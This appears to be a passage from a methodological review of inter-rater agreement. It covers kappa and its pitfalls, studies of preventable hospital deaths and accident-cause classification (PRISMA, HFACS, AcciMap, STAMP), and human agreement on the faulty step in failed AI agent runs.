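| One named step | Exact agreement, averaged over pairs | Near agreement, and kappa or alpha with chance defined |
| One of a few agents | Kappa | Exact agreement, and how often reviewers blamed each agent |
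| A yes/no flag on every step | Positive agreement | Kappa, and the number of flags per reviewer |
| A rating | Single-reviewer ICC, absolute agreement | The consistency version, and the spread of scores |

### Verbal grades

Many studies describe kappa values in words. On the usual scale, 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch introduced this scale in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (1977), where they needed labels to discuss two neurologists' diagnoses of multiple sclerosis. They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered no evidence for them. Researchers have since cited the paper more than 92,000 times.

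The grades are the same whatever the verdict is used for, but a kappa of 0.65 may be high enough for choosing which part of an agent to examine first and too low for deciding which company pays damages. The grade also depends on the formula used. Agreement on the flagged run above is "fair" by Cohen's kappa and "almost perfect" by PABAK.

The grades also don't account for small samples. In an example from Moons and Vandervieren, three teachers marked six students' answers to a maths question and reached a kappa of 0.69, or "substantial". When the researchers repeatedly redrew the six answers at random and recalculated kappa, only 89% of the results reached "substantial". The highest grade they could support with 95% confidence was "fair". Even with the 100 runs in the invented example, the margin of error is about ±0.15 for the agent and ±0.10 for the step.

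### How reported agreement gets inflated

Even a correctly calculated figure can overstate agreement if the verdicts were changed or filtered first. A common example is dropping the cases that reviewers could not settle.

Imagine three reviewers who each judge the same 1,000 runs. Each names the right step 60% of the time, independently of the others, and when two are wrong they never choose the same wrong step. Any two reviewers then agree only when both are right, which happens in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of runs. The runs divide up like this:

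| Reviewers who are right | Runs | Agreeing pairs in each run |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 216 | 3 of 3 |
| Two | 432 | 1 of 3 |
| One or none | 352 | 0 of 3 |

If the researchers keep only the 648 runs in which at least two reviewers agree, pairwise agreement is (216 + 432/3) / 648, or about 56%. This is 20 points higher than before, even though the reviewers are no better.

Dropping unsettled runs is a reasonable way to build an answer key. In this example, the majority is right in every run that remains. But the 56% does not predict how often two reviewers will agree on a new run, because nobody can tell beforehand whether that run will be settled.

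Multiplying the published figure by the share of runs kept corrects for the dropped runs, because those runs contain no agreeing pairs. A published figure of 0.56 with 64.8% of runs kept becomes about 0.36. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports 66.7% pairwise agreement for 86 of 110 coding runs, which the same correction lowers to about 52%.

The choice of what to count can change the reported agreement even more. At least two of the same three reviewers agree in 65% of all the runs, and all three agree in 22%. A researcher could truthfully report either figure as their agreement.

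Agreement can also look high because it was measured after discussion. If two physicians discuss every disputed case until they settle it, their agreement will be 100%, but another pair might settle the same cases differently. Agreement between individual scores from before the discussion measures how reliable one reviewer is. To measure how reliable the verdicts reached through discussion are, researchers need to have at least two separate groups review the same cases and compare their verdicts.

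Reviewers may also see an AI model's draft answer before they give their own, as Qi and colleagues' annotators did. If both members of a pair from the earlier example, with 36% agreement, simply accepted the draft in 30% of runs, regardless of difficulty, their agreement would rise to 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.36 ≈ 55%, whether the draft was right or wrong. Researchers cannot measure this effect by comparing drafts with final labels, because reviewers may match a good draft without relying on it. They would have to withhold the draft from a random share of the runs and measure agreement on those runs.

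### Checklist for a published agreement figure

- **What did the reviewers decide?** Check whether they named a step or an agent, flagged steps or gave a rating, and which definition of the responsible step they used.
- **Which cases are in the figure?** Compare the number reviewed with the number kept. If the researchers kept only cases where at least two of three reviewers agreed, multiply pairwise agreement by the share kept.
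- **Had the reviewers conferred?** Look for the scores from before any discussion.
- **What had they seen?** A model's draft or a colleague's answer can raise agreement. So can a prepared summary, because everyone then starts from the same selection of facts.
- **What counts as agreement?** With three or more reviewers, find out whether the figure refers to pairs, majorities or unanimous verdicts. For near agreement, compare the tolerance with the length of the runs.
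- **How much agreement would chance produce?** Look for both the raw percentage and kappa, and for the definition of chance behind the kappa.
- **How common was the thing judged?** If it was rare, look for positive agreement and for how often each reviewer reported it.
- **Is the figure for one reviewer or an average of several?** An average says little about a verdict that one person will give alone.
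- **How large is the margin of error?** Count runs, not steps. By Vanbelle and colleagues' calculation, three reviewers making a yes/no judgment need about 144 cases to pin down an agreement of 80% to within five points either way.
- **Does the conclusion rest on a word such as "substantial"?** Go back to the number, and ask how many wrong verdicts the intended use can tolerate.

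## Agreement in hospital reviews and accident investigations

Researchers have measured agreement between hospital reviewers since the 1980s. In most of their studies, reviewers judge whether care harmed the patient and whether better care would have prevented the harm, but not which step was responsible. Studies of incident reports and accidents come closer to measuring agreement on the responsible step, because the reviewers have to name causes.

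### Preventable deaths

In 1999, the US Institute of Medicine estimated that medical errors might kill between 44,000 and 98,000 hospital patients a year. The estimate came from two studies in which physicians read case notes. Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer examined the reliability of such reviews in *Estimating hospital deaths due to medical errors* (2001). Internists reviewed the records of patients who had died at seven hospitals for US military veterans. They rated 22.7% of the deaths as at least possibly preventable and 6% as probably or definitely preventable, according to Patient Safety Alert's *New report confirms quality problems are extensive*. Hayward and Hofer then estimated that about 0.5% of the patients who died would have lived another three months with the best possible care. Newspapers converted this to 5,000 to 15,000 deaths a year and reported that the Institute had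 exaggerated.

Lucian Leape, a co-author of the Institute's report, objected that an error matters even if the patient was dying anyway. He also thought the sample was too small and unrepresentative, and suspected that the reviewers, as physicians, wanted hospitals to look safe. He pointed out that the 6% was close to the 8% in the Harvard study the Institute had relied on.

That last point is a fair defence of the overall rate, but not of individual verdicts. Two physicians can each call six deaths in a hundred preventable without choosing any of the same deaths. Hayward told Patient Safety Alert that many of the "errors" were really differences of opinion about difficult decisions in very sick patients.

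Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues (2016), in *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals*, measured how large those differences were. They reanalysed 111 of the American deaths and added 191 British ones, all among patients over 65 with breathing problems. The 35 physicians had a day or more of training and produced about 1,000 reviews. For each death they chose one of five grades, from "definitely" to "definitely not" preventable, and gave a percentage.

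The two answers were usually consistent with each other, so the physicians could evidently use both scales. But the reliability of a single review was only 0.27 for the British deaths and 0.23 for the American ones. About three quarters of the variation in the ratings did not come from differences between the deaths.

Little of this disagreement arises because some reviewers are stricter than others. On the five-grade scale, differences in overall strictness made up 14% of the variation in the British data and 17% in the American data. Around 60% of the variation arose because particular physicians gave particular cases unexpectedly high or low ratings. No physician rated the same file twice, so the study can't separate real differences of opinion from inconsistency in a physician's own ratings.

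Noise like this also inflates the estimated number of preventable deaths, because most deaths are unpreventable and some of those are misjudged. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 deaths were preventable, and that a reviewer recognises half of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The reviewer reports 59 preventable deaths, 10 correctly and 49 wrongly, which is about three times the true number. In the real data, reviewers rated the death as probably or definitely preventable in about 9% of reviews. After Manaseki-Holland and colleagues adjusted for the reviewers' inconsistency, the figure for deaths fell below 1%. The adjusted figure still estimates what an average physician would think, which may differ from what better care would have achieved.

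Reliability is typically low in these reviews. Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues (2019) gathered 23 studies from 1985 to 2017 and found that kappa for a single review ranged from 0.10 to 0.50 when physicians judged whether a death was preventable, and from 0.21 to 0.76 for adverse events. Part of this gap probably arises because kappa tends to be lower when one verdict is rare, and larger studies since 2008 have mostly found that only 3% to 6% of deaths were preventable.

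### The Ottawa latent class analysis

In Kobewka and colleagues' Ottawa study of 480 deaths, four physicians rated each death from the same summary, and the intraclass correlation for a single physician was only 0.14. To prepare the summary, a physician and a nurse each read the patient's full record, and another physician merged their notes. The summary described every aspect of care that the two readers thought could have been better, without judging whether it was appropriate. Agreement should have been unusually high, because all four raters had the same selection of facts and the same possible errors in front of them.

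Nobody knew which deaths were truly preventable, so Kobewka and colleagues used latent class analysis, which estimates a hidden grouping from several imperfect judgments. They divided the 0–100 ratings into four bands and assumed that there were two hidden groups of deaths. In simplified form, the model gives the probability of any set of four ratings as:

> P(*r*₁, *r*₂, *r*₃, *r*₄) = π · *p*(*r*₁) *p*(*r*₂) *p*(*r*₃) *p*(*r*₄) + (1 − π) · *q*(*r*₁) *q*(*r*₂) *q*(*r*₃) *q*(*r*₄)

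Here π is the share of deaths in one group, *p*(*r*) is the chance that a rating for a death in that group falls in band *r*, and *q*(*r*) is the same chance for the other group. Multiplying the chances assumes that the four ratings of a death are independent once we know its group. A computer searches for the values of π, *p* and *q* that best fit the physicians' ratings. If high ratings fall on the same deaths more often than they would by luck, the fitted model has one group in which high ratings are more likely.

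The best fit had a small group, which the researchers labelled "possibly preventable", and a large one, which they labelled "nonpreventable":

| Rating | Possibly preventable (8.4% of deaths) | Nonpreventable (91.6% of deaths) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 25 | 50% | 97% |
| 26 to 50 | 25% | 2% |
| Above 50 | 25% | 0.6% |

A physician who reviewed a possibly preventable death had about a 50% chance of putting it in the lowest band and only a 25% chance of rating it above 50. If the ratings are independent, as the model assumes, three or more of the four physicians would rate such a death above 50 only about 5% of the time, so a majority vote would miss nearly all of these deaths. False alarms were less of a problem, since about 79% of the ratings above 50 went to possibly preventable deaths.

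These numbers are rough. The confidence interval for the one-in-four chance runs from 0 to 32%. *Preventable Deaths at Acute Care Hospitals*, a thesis on the same set of 480 deaths, estimated that the small group made up 6.2% of deaths, with an interval from 0 to 15.2%.

The method also can't show which deaths better care would have prevented. It finds deaths that physicians tended to rate higher, and the researchers chose the labels afterwards. All four physicians knew that the patient had died and read the same summary. If the summary made a reasonable decision look like an error, several physicians might give high ratings, and the model would treat their shared mistake as a property of the death.

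### The same committee, years later

Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, tested whether a committee at a university hospital in Maastricht would repeat its own verdicts. One specialist studied each file and presented it to at least three colleagues, and the committee decided together. The researchers asked the committee to review again 50 deaths that it had reviewed in earlier years, and withheld the original verdicts.

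In 41 of the 50 cases, the committee gave the same answer both times about whether an adverse event had occurred (kappa 0.64). In 15 of 23 cases, its answers matched on whether the event was preventable (kappa 0.32). It judged 17 of those 23 events potentially preventable the first time and 11 the second time.

The committee's answers seem to have depended heavily on who presented the case. When a different specialist presented it the second time, the committee gave the same answer about preventability in only 5 of 11 cases (kappa 0.03). When the same specialist presented it again, the answers matched in 10 of 12 cases (kappa 0.64). (Klein and colleagues report 57% agreement for this second group, but kappa can't exceed raw agreement, and their other figures imply 10 of 12.) With so few cases, the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, the committee was partly endorsing the view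 of the specialist who had read the file.

Klein and colleagues blame the lack of a clear definition of preventability. This would fit the pattern, since each specialist may have consistently applied their own definition. It would also explain why the committee did much better on adverse events, for which it had a more concrete definition.

The committee also chose a cause from a standard list whenever it found an event preventable. Nine cases had a cause from both rounds, and the causes matched in seven. The confidence interval for kappa runs from 0 to 1, so the true agreement could be anywhere from chance to perfect.

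### Root causes in incident reports

*Analysis of unintended events in hospitals* (Smits, Janssen and colleagues, 2009) is a better test of whether reviewers find the same causes. It tested PRISMA, the causal-tree method, on 300 events that experienced analysts had already worked through. These came from 2,028 events reported in 30 Dutch hospital units.

The researchers had the events in 150 of these reports analysed again and compared the root causes in the original and new trees. The descriptions agreed in 54% of comparisons, partly in 17% and not at all in 29%. Kappa for the number of root causes was 0.46.

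The other 150 reports were used to test whether analysts would put root causes into the same categories. The classification has 20 subcategories within five main categories, which include technical, organisational and human causes. A human cause might be a failure to verify something or a lack of coordination. Kappa was 0.71 for the main categories and 0.63 for the subcategories. Analysts disagreed most often about external causes, which lie in another department or outside the hospital.

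Smits and colleagues conclude that PRISMA is reliable. PSNet, the US government's patient safety site, summarizes their paper and describes the agreement on the number and type of causes as "only moderate".

The 29% looks worse given how simple the events were, since simple events leave analysts little room to disagree. In Smits and colleagues' study of emergency departments, which used reports from the same database, half of the events had a single root cause and another 39% had two. Many were minor incidents, such as a long wait for a laboratory result. If the reports in the reliability test had a similar mix, two analysts would have matched on the number of causes about 41% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.46 would mean they actually matched about two thirds of the time.

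Whether this level of agreement is good enough depends on how a hospital uses the results. PRISMA's designers recommend combining at least 50 events into a profile that shows, say, how many causes were organisational. Some disagreements about single events will cancel out in a profile, but they can't when a hospital acts on one analysis of one event. If 29% of root causes have no counterpart in a second analysis, it is reasonable to call the profile reliable, but not the single tree. In the invented morphine case, one analyst might stop at the pharmacist's failure to call the doctor, which would lead the hospital to retrain the pharmacist. Another might continue to the decision to stock two strengths, which would lead it to change the stock.

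### Classifying the causes of accidents

Researchers have tested the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) more than most other accident analysis methods. Douglas Wiegmann and Scott Shappell developed it from James Reason's model of active failures and latent conditions. Its four tiers are unsafe acts, preconditions for unsafe acts, unsafe supervision and organisational influences. In the usual version, these contain 19 categories, such as "decision error" and "physical environment".

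In *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, Ergai (2013) asked 125 people with similar HFACS training to categorize 95 causes taken from real accident reports. On average, two people agreed on the tier for 84.8% of the causes and on the category for 68.7%. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.79 for tiers and 0.67 for categories.

Agreement varied widely between categories. Alpha was 0.82 for both "physical environment" and "failed to correct a known problem", but 0.46 for "decision error" and 0.56 for "skill-based error", which covers slips in well-practised actions. To tell these two errors apart, a reviewer has to judge what the person was thinking. A reviewer of the morphine case would have the same difficulty with the nurse, who may have decided that the alert was false or may have dismissed it out of habit.

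Ergai's test favored HFACS because the participants never had to find a cause, and because the list contained five causes for each category, so no category was rare. In the journal version, *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016) conclude that the method is reliable, but that conclusion applies only to sorting causes that someone else has already identified.

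In *HFACS with an additional level of granularity* (O'Connor, 2008), the reviewers had to select the causes themselves. The study used the US military's version of HFACS, which adds 147 detailed codes, such as "checklist error" and "overconfidence". As a graded assignment on a safety course, 123 naval aviators read an account of a real accident and marked the codes that applied. Of these, 58 read about an aeroplane accident and 65 about a helicopter accident.

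The aviators agreed well about what had not contributed. In the aeroplane accident, for instance, almost nobody marked any of the 11 codes for the physical environment. They agreed less about what had contributed. Only seven codes for the aeroplane accident were marked by at least half of the aviators, and the most popular, "breakdown in visual scan", was marked by 78%. None of the codes that a majority chose in either accident reached O'Connor's threshold for acceptable agreement.

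That threshold was strict, because a code could reach it only if about 89% of the aviators made the same choice about it. This is much more likely for an irrelevant code than for a debatable one. The percentages are simpler to interpret, because the share who marked a code is also the chance that another aviator from the same group would mark it. For the codes that a majority chose in the two accidents, this chance ran from 50% to 88%. So the aviators shared a core set of causes, but the rest of their lists differed.

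The aviators also disagreed with the experts, two psychologists with experience of accident investigation. The experts agreed on 21 codes for the aeroplane accident and 26 for the helicopter accident, and the aviators matched them more often than chance on only 15 of these 47 codes. Only 14% of the aviators marked the routine rule-breaking that the experts saw in the aeroplane accident. Some of this disagreement may reflect different views of how long the list should be, since the experts listed three times as many codes as a majority of the aviators supported. As in the Dutch hospitals, people who see similar things in a report can differ over how many of them to count as causes.

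A good overall agreement figure can easily hide disagreement about causes. In a follow-up study, *Evaluation of a human factors analysis and classification system* (O'Connor, Walliser and Philips, 2010), 22 officers coded an interview with someone who had been in a dangerous flying incident. The mean kappa was 0.75, but of the codes that officers selected as causes, an average of only 22.5% had the support of at least half the group.

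In some studies, reviewers coded whole accidents using the broader categories and agreed reasonably well. *HFACS analysis of ROC air force aviation accidents* covered 523 accidents in Taiwan's air force and reports kappas between 0.44 and 0.83, depending on the category. In *Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell, two of whom created HFACS, reviewed 14 papers and found that most reported acceptable reliability. In a published reply, Burnham, of the Air Force Safety Center, wrote that the US Air Force had stopped coding less serious ground accidents in October 2015 because the military version was unreliable. Both can be right, because the military version has far more codes, and O'Connor's results suggest that it has too many and that they are too similar.

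### Several analyses of one accident

Reviewers using HFACS choose from a list of categories. With other methods, they draw a diagram of how the causes fit together. An AcciMap sorts the contributing factors into levels, from equipment and front-line staff up to government, and connects them with arrows. STAMP treats an accident as a failure of control, so its analysts look for places where one part of a system failed to direct another part or did not get the information it needed.

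*Four studies, two methods, one accident* (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2018) compared four published analyses of the 2014 sinking of the Sewol, a South Korean ferry. Two used the AcciMap method and two used STAMP. The AcciMap analyses shared 38% of their causal factors and the STAMP analyses shared 65%. The overlap between the two methods was 8%.

Filho and colleagues suggest that a more structured method gives more reliable results. Their comparison is weak evidence for that, because it rests on one pair of analyses for each method, and any two teams may happen to think alike. The 8% overlap between methods is more striking. Filho and colleagues call it a measure of validity, but it doesn't show that either method is wrong. For example, an AcciMap could list a missing safety inspection as a factor at the regulator's level, while a STAMP analysis could list it as a failure of feedback. The gap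 may therefore be partly a difference in wording and partly one of substance. Either way, someone who reads only one of the reports gets a very different list of things to fix from someone who reads only the other.

In *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023), thirty practitioners, most of them new to the methods, analysed the 2018 crash in Arizona in which an automated Uber test car killed a pedestrian. For the AcciMap, the researchers supplied 37 contributing factors, so the participants did not have to find them. The participants assigned each factor to one of eight levels and then drew the causal links. They repeated the whole exercise four weeks later, and the researchers compared ten of the more experienced participants with one another.

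The main measure was the hit rate, which is the share of one analysis that also appears in the other:

| AcciMap task | Two different analysts | Same analyst, four weeks apart |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning a factor to a level | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Drawing causal links | 0.27 | 0.36 |

The figures are medians for different analysts and means for the same analyst. On average, an analyst who drew the links again a month later reproduced little more than a third of them. Much of the disagreement between different analysts must therefore come from unstable judgments rather than settled differences of opinion. The participants were beginners with only an hour for each analysis, so professional investigators with more time would probably do better.

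Agreement between analysts was again somewhat higher with STAMP. A correlation combining hits, misses and false alarms was 0.49 for STAMP and 0.31 for AcciMap. However, the STAMP task had only 17 factors, and the researchers supplied a diagram of who controlled what. No method reached the 0.80 hit rate that the researchers considered acceptable.

*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* also describes an experiment by Igene, Johnson and Long (2022) in which three teams made AcciMaps of a healthcare case. The teams drew 15, 31 and 21 links. They identified factors close to the event more consistently than factors at the organisational level. Organisational factors, like the decision in the morphine case to stock two strengths, often leave no direct trace in the record.

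### When official investigators disagree

Professional accident investigators have months or years, physical evidence and the power to order tests. They rarely repeat each other's work independently, so they have no agreement rate comparable to those for hospital reviewers. But some official investigations have ended with two incompatible findings.

EgyptAir Flight 990 crashed into the Atlantic in October 1999 on its way from New York to Cairo, killing all 217 people on board. The captain had left the cockpit and the relief first officer was alone at the controls when the Boeing 767 went into a steep dive. Egypt delegated the investigation to the US National Transportation Safety Board. In its 2002 report, the board attributed the crash to the relief first officer's inputs to the flight controls and said it had not determined why he made them. Egypt's civil aviation authority concluded instead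 that he had not deliberately put the aircraft into a dive, and that a mechanical fault in the elevators, the surfaces on the tail that pitch the nose up or down, was a plausible cause.

Both sides had the same flight recorders and agreed on when the dive began, but they disagreed about whether a person or a machine had moved the elevators. A study that asked them only to mark the responsible moment on a timeline might have counted this as agreement. Both countries also had something at stake, since the airline was Egyptian and the manufacturer American.

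Members of the Canadian Aviation Safety Board disagreed about what caused the crash of Arrow Air Flight 1285. The chartered DC-8 was carrying American soldiers home in December 1985 when it crashed just after taking off from Gander in Newfoundland, killing all 256 people aboard. Five of the board's nine members concluded that the aircraft had stalled, most probably because of ice on its wings. The other four found no convincing evidence of ice and argued that a fire had broken out on the aircraft, possibly after an explosion. In 1989 Willard Estey, a former judge of Canada's Supreme Court, reviewed the case and found that the evidence supported neither conclusion.

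Here the two groups would have marked different points on the timeline. If ice brought the aircraft down, the responsible step was probably the decision to take off without removing it. If there was an explosion, the crew may have made no relevant mistake. More careful definitions would not have helped, because the investigators disagreed about what had physically happened.

These two cases show that investigators with expertise, time and a great deal of evidence can still disagree about the cause. The cases stand out because official disagreement is unusual, so they can't be used to estimate how often investigators disagree.

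### Naming a cause and naming its type

Across these studies, reviewers seem to agree better when someone hands them a cause and asks what type it is than when they have to choose the causes themselves:

| Method | Sorting causes that someone has supplied | Choosing causes or links |
|---|---|---|
| PRISMA | Kappa 0.63 to 0.71 (Smits and colleagues) | 54% the same, 17% partly the same (Smits and colleagues) |
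| HFACS | Alpha 0.67 to 0.79 (Ergai) | Aviators matched experts above chance on 15 of 47 codes (O'Connor) |
| AcciMap | Hit rate 0.57 (*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*) | Hit rate 0.27 (*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*) |

The pattern is plausible but weaker than it looks in the table. The two studies in the HFACS row used different versions of the system. O'Connor's aviators chose from 147 codes and Ergai's participants from 19 categories, so some of the difference in agreement must come from the length of the list.

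The PRISMA figures allow a fairer comparison because they come from the same research team and similar reports. The 54% agreement on root causes includes agreement by chance, but correcting for this would lower the figure only a little, since two analysts are unlikely to write down the same root cause by luck. If partial matches count as half, agreement on the causes rises to 62.5%, about the same as the kappa of 0.63 for sorting into subcategories. Agreement on sorting is then clearly higher only for the five main categories.

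The AcciMap results support the pattern best, because the same people did both tasks on the same accident. Chance can't explain the gap between the tasks, since a random guess would rarely pick the right level out of eight or the right link among 37 factors. However, the participants were choosing links between causes, which may be harder than choosing the causes. Participants also didn't always agree when sorting. When they classified the supplied STAMP factors as particular failures of control or feedback, the hit rate between analysts was only 0.56. Agreement was also low for the "decision error" category in HFACS.

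Reviewers agree fairly well on broad types of cause, especially when the types are visible things such as equipment or weather. When the types are finer or depend on someone's state of mind, reviewers agree only a little more than they do when naming the causes themselves. None of these studies compared the two tasks directly by having the same reviewers list an accident's causes independently and then sort one common list.

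None of the researchers asked reviewers to pick a single step from a numbered record either. The Ottawa physicians came close by describing what someone could have done differently to prevent each death, but Kobewka and colleagues measured agreement only on the physicians' ratings. Klein and colleagues did compare named causes, in nine cases. The aviators in O'Connor's study could mark as many codes as they liked.

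The PRISMA test is the closest comparison to choosing one responsible step, because so many events in that database had only one root cause that an analyst was often, in effect, naming a single cause. Its result, 54% full agreement and 71% with partial matches included, is the best human benchmark from these fields for that task. The trained analysts worked on short, mostly minor incidents, and they described causes in their own words, so two descriptions could match without identifying exactly the same action. Both conditions should make agreement easier than for two people who must each choose one step from a 156-step log.

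## Agreement on the faulty step in AI agent runs

People who review agent logs usually have to choose one numbered step as the faulty one, so researchers can count how often two reviewers choose the same step. Published agreement rates range from 25% to 91%. The highest rates come from reviewers who had seen AI models' proposed answers before giving their own.

### Long runs

The best evidence on long runs comes from *LongRCA Bench*. Its 1,140 failed runs average 156 steps and cover tasks such as travel planning, software repair and web browsing. The reviewers were 22 master's and doctoral students in computer science. Each named the responsible step and the responsible role, meaning an agent's job in the team, such as planner or checker. An AI model summarised the activity in each part of the log to help reviewers navigate it, but did not judge causes. A review typically took 30 to 40 minutes.

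Most runs had only one reviewer, but 294 had two or three, which gives 310 pairs of independent reviews. Reviewers named the same role in 66.1% of pairs and the same step in 40.3%:

| | All 310 pairs | 205 pairs naming the same role | 105 pairs naming different roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same step | 40.3% | 59.0% | 3.8% |
| Within five steps | 50.3% | 67.3% | 17.1% |
| More than 20 steps apart | 38.1% | 24.4% | 64.8% |
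| Median distance in steps | 5 | 0 | 42 |

Of the 185 pairs that named different steps, only 31 chose steps within five of each other, and 118 chose steps more than 20 apart. Most reviewers who disagreed had probably picked different errors, because disagreement over where the same error began would mostly produce small gaps.

Some of the higher agreement on roles than on steps comes from chance. The most common role for each source of tasks accounts for about 40% of the final labels, so chance agreement on the role is roughly between 16% (that share squared) and 40%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore between 0.43 and 0.60 for the role and about 0.40 for the step, where chance agreement is close to zero.

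Before the main round, the same group of students practised on 100 other runs, with about three reviewers for each. Two reviewers of the same run named the same step 24.7% of the time and the same role 53.7% of the time. The researchers then improved how reviewers searched the logs and recorded evidence, but left the definition and the decision rules unchanged. Agreement on the step rose from 25% to 40% in the main round. That rise is too large to be luck, although the later runs may have been easier. If practice caused it, people reviewing agent logs for the first time would agree less than 40% of the time.

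Zhang, Feng and colleagues calculated these figures before two experts settled the disagreements and before they dropped 60 of 1,200 runs as ambiguous or poorly supported. The figures therefore include the disputed runs as disagreements.

The disagreement had little effect on comparisons between automatic fault-finding methods. The researchers replaced the final label of each of the 294 runs with the answer of one randomly chosen reviewer, and repeated this 10,000 times. The same method was the most accurate at identifying the exact faulty step every time. Labels can still be used to tell which of two methods is better over hundreds of runs, even if they are too unreliable to settle what went wrong in one run.

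### Experts who could flag any step

Reviewers could flag as many steps as they liked in MP-Bench, a set of 289 failed runs from In and colleagues. The team hired three experts, with between five and more than ten years of experience in AI, through a freelance platform after interviews and a trial. A hand-designed team of agents produced 169 of the runs. These average 33 steps, and each took an expert about 31 minutes to review. Automatically assembled teams produced the other 120, which average 8 steps and took about 14 minutes each. Each expert spent around 115 hours in total.

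Of the steps that at least one expert flagged, all three flagged 16.2%, two flagged 27.8% and only one flagged the remaining 56.1%. A developer who has one expert's list is in a better position than these numbers suggest, because a step that all three flagged appears on every list, while a step that only one flagged appears on one. For every 100 flagged steps, the flags divide up like this:

| Experts who flagged the step | Steps | Flags | Flags that a randomly chosen second expert would share |
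|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 16.2 | 48.6 | 48.6 |
| Two | 27.8 | 55.6 | 27.8 |
| One | 56.1 | 56.1 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 160.3 | 76.4 |

A second expert would confirm a flagged step about 48% of the time (76.4 / 160.3). For 35% of flags, neither of the other two experts would agree.

Some of these matches are luck, especially in the short runs. If two people each flag two of eight steps at random, a quarter of each person's flags will match the other's on average. The published split combines short and long runs, so it doesn't show how much lower agreement was on the long ones.

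### Who&When and the consensus procedure

Most of this research builds on Who&When, a set of 184 logs averaging 22 steps that Zhang, Yin and colleagues published in 2025. Three experts each labelled a third of the logs alone and marked between 15% and 30% of their labels as uncertain. They then discussed the uncertain cases until everyone was persuaded, without a majority vote. Finally, each expert checked another's labels and reopened any that seemed inconsistent. The three spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours on the work, or about 27 minutes combined per log.

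This is a sensible way to produce labels, but it doesn't measure how often experts agree, because only one person labelled each log from scratch and whoever checked it later could already see that person's label. Zhang, Yin and colleagues charted how often the experts disagreed when they voted on each other's uncertain labels. The experts found those cases hard, so they probably disagreed more often on them than they would have on the whole set.

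Chen and colleagues used almost the same procedure for TraceElephant, a set of 220 failed runs. Their three annotators each had at least a year's experience building and debugging teams of agents. Before any discussion, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 for the faulty agent and 0.64 for the faulty step. Chen and colleagues don't say whether they counted all mismatches equally. If they did, an alpha of 0.64 would mean roughly 64% exact agreement, because two people rarely name the same step by chance. They also write that they divided the runs evenly among the annotators, so it is unclear how many runs had the two independent verdicts that alpha requires.

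If the 64% figure is right, better records may partly explain it. The TraceElephant logs contain the instructions and messages each agent received, while the Who&When logs contain mostly what the agents produced. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of the Who&When failures, a developer could not reliably find the cause from the outputs alone. Reviewers who have to guess at missing information will often guess differently. Chen and colleagues did not test this on human reviewers, but when they hid the inputs and the system description from a model reviewer, its accuracy at identifying the faulty step fell from 30% to 17%.

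### Higher figures from reviewers who saw drafts

The highest agreement comes from TrajErrBench, Qi and colleagues' set of labelled failures. Three reviewers from a trained pool of 20 read each run. In 400 customer-service runs averaging 29 steps, pairs of reviewers named the same step 91.2% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.91. In 86 coding runs averaging 120 steps, they did so 66.7% of the time, and kappa was 0.674.

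Counting the 24 coding runs that Qi and colleagues dropped because no two reviewers agreed lowers pairwise agreement to about 52%.

These reviewers had much more help than the others. They received the correct task specification and details of the failure, such as which software tests the agent's code had failed. They also saw three draft answers, one each from GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

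Zhao and colleagues also gave their reviewers draft labels from Claude Opus 4.6, with cited evidence. Their failed coding runs have a median of 27 steps and a mean of 42. Two people independently checked each run, and their Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.78 to 0.94 across the main labels. Zhao and colleagues don't report the kappa for each label, so the value for the decisive error could be at either end of that range. The first visible sign of trouble may well have been easier to agree on than the decisive error, because it is often an explicit error message.

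| Study | Average steps per run | Model's answer shown first | Agreement on the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LongRCA Bench* | 156 | No | 40% |
| In and colleagues | 33 and 8 | No | 48% of flags confirmed |
| Chen and colleagues | 29 and 20 in two of three systems | No | Alpha 0.64 |
| Qi and colleagues, customer service | 29 | Yes, three | 91% |
| Qi and colleagues, coding | 120 | Yes, three | 67%, or about 52% with the dropped runs |
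| Zhao and colleagues | 42 | Yes, one | Kappa 0.78 to 0.94, depending on the label |

### Why the figures differ

Run length probably explains part of the spread. Qi and colleagues used the same reviewer pool, instructions and three models for both sets of runs, and agreement fell from 91% on the short runs to about 52% on the long ones. Longer logs contain more mistakes to choose from, and the evidence about each is more scattered.

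But the two sets also contain different kinds of tasks. The customer-service agents worked under a written policy, which often makes a mistake easy to recognise, while coding tasks seldom come with a rule that identifies a mistake so directly. In one customer-service run, a customer asked for an upgrade costing no more than $200. Upgrading both flights would have cost $408, so at step 25 the agent offered to upgrade only the outbound flight for $152. The upgrade then failed at payment several times, and the agent passed the customer to a human. The agent had made other mistakes too, such as forgetting a $30 insurance fee, but anyone who knows the airline's policy can see that the offer at step 25 broke it, because every flight in a booking must have the same cabin class.

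The experts hired by In and colleagues confirmed only half of each other's flags, even though their runs were short, so length can't fully explain the disagreement. Hurried reading may have lowered agreement among the students who read the LongRCA logs, since they spent only about 13 seconds per step. It is a less likely explanation for the experts, who spent almost a minute per step on the 33-step runs.

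The number of steps also depends on how researchers count them. Chen and colleagues found that some Who&When logs seem to have almost 80 steps, although the system that produced them called its language model only about 29 times per run. Who&When counts the choice of the next agent as several separate steps. Finer counting makes it harder for reviewers to agree on the exact step. In *LongRCA Bench*, however, agreement would rise only to 50% even if answers within five steps of each other counted as the same.

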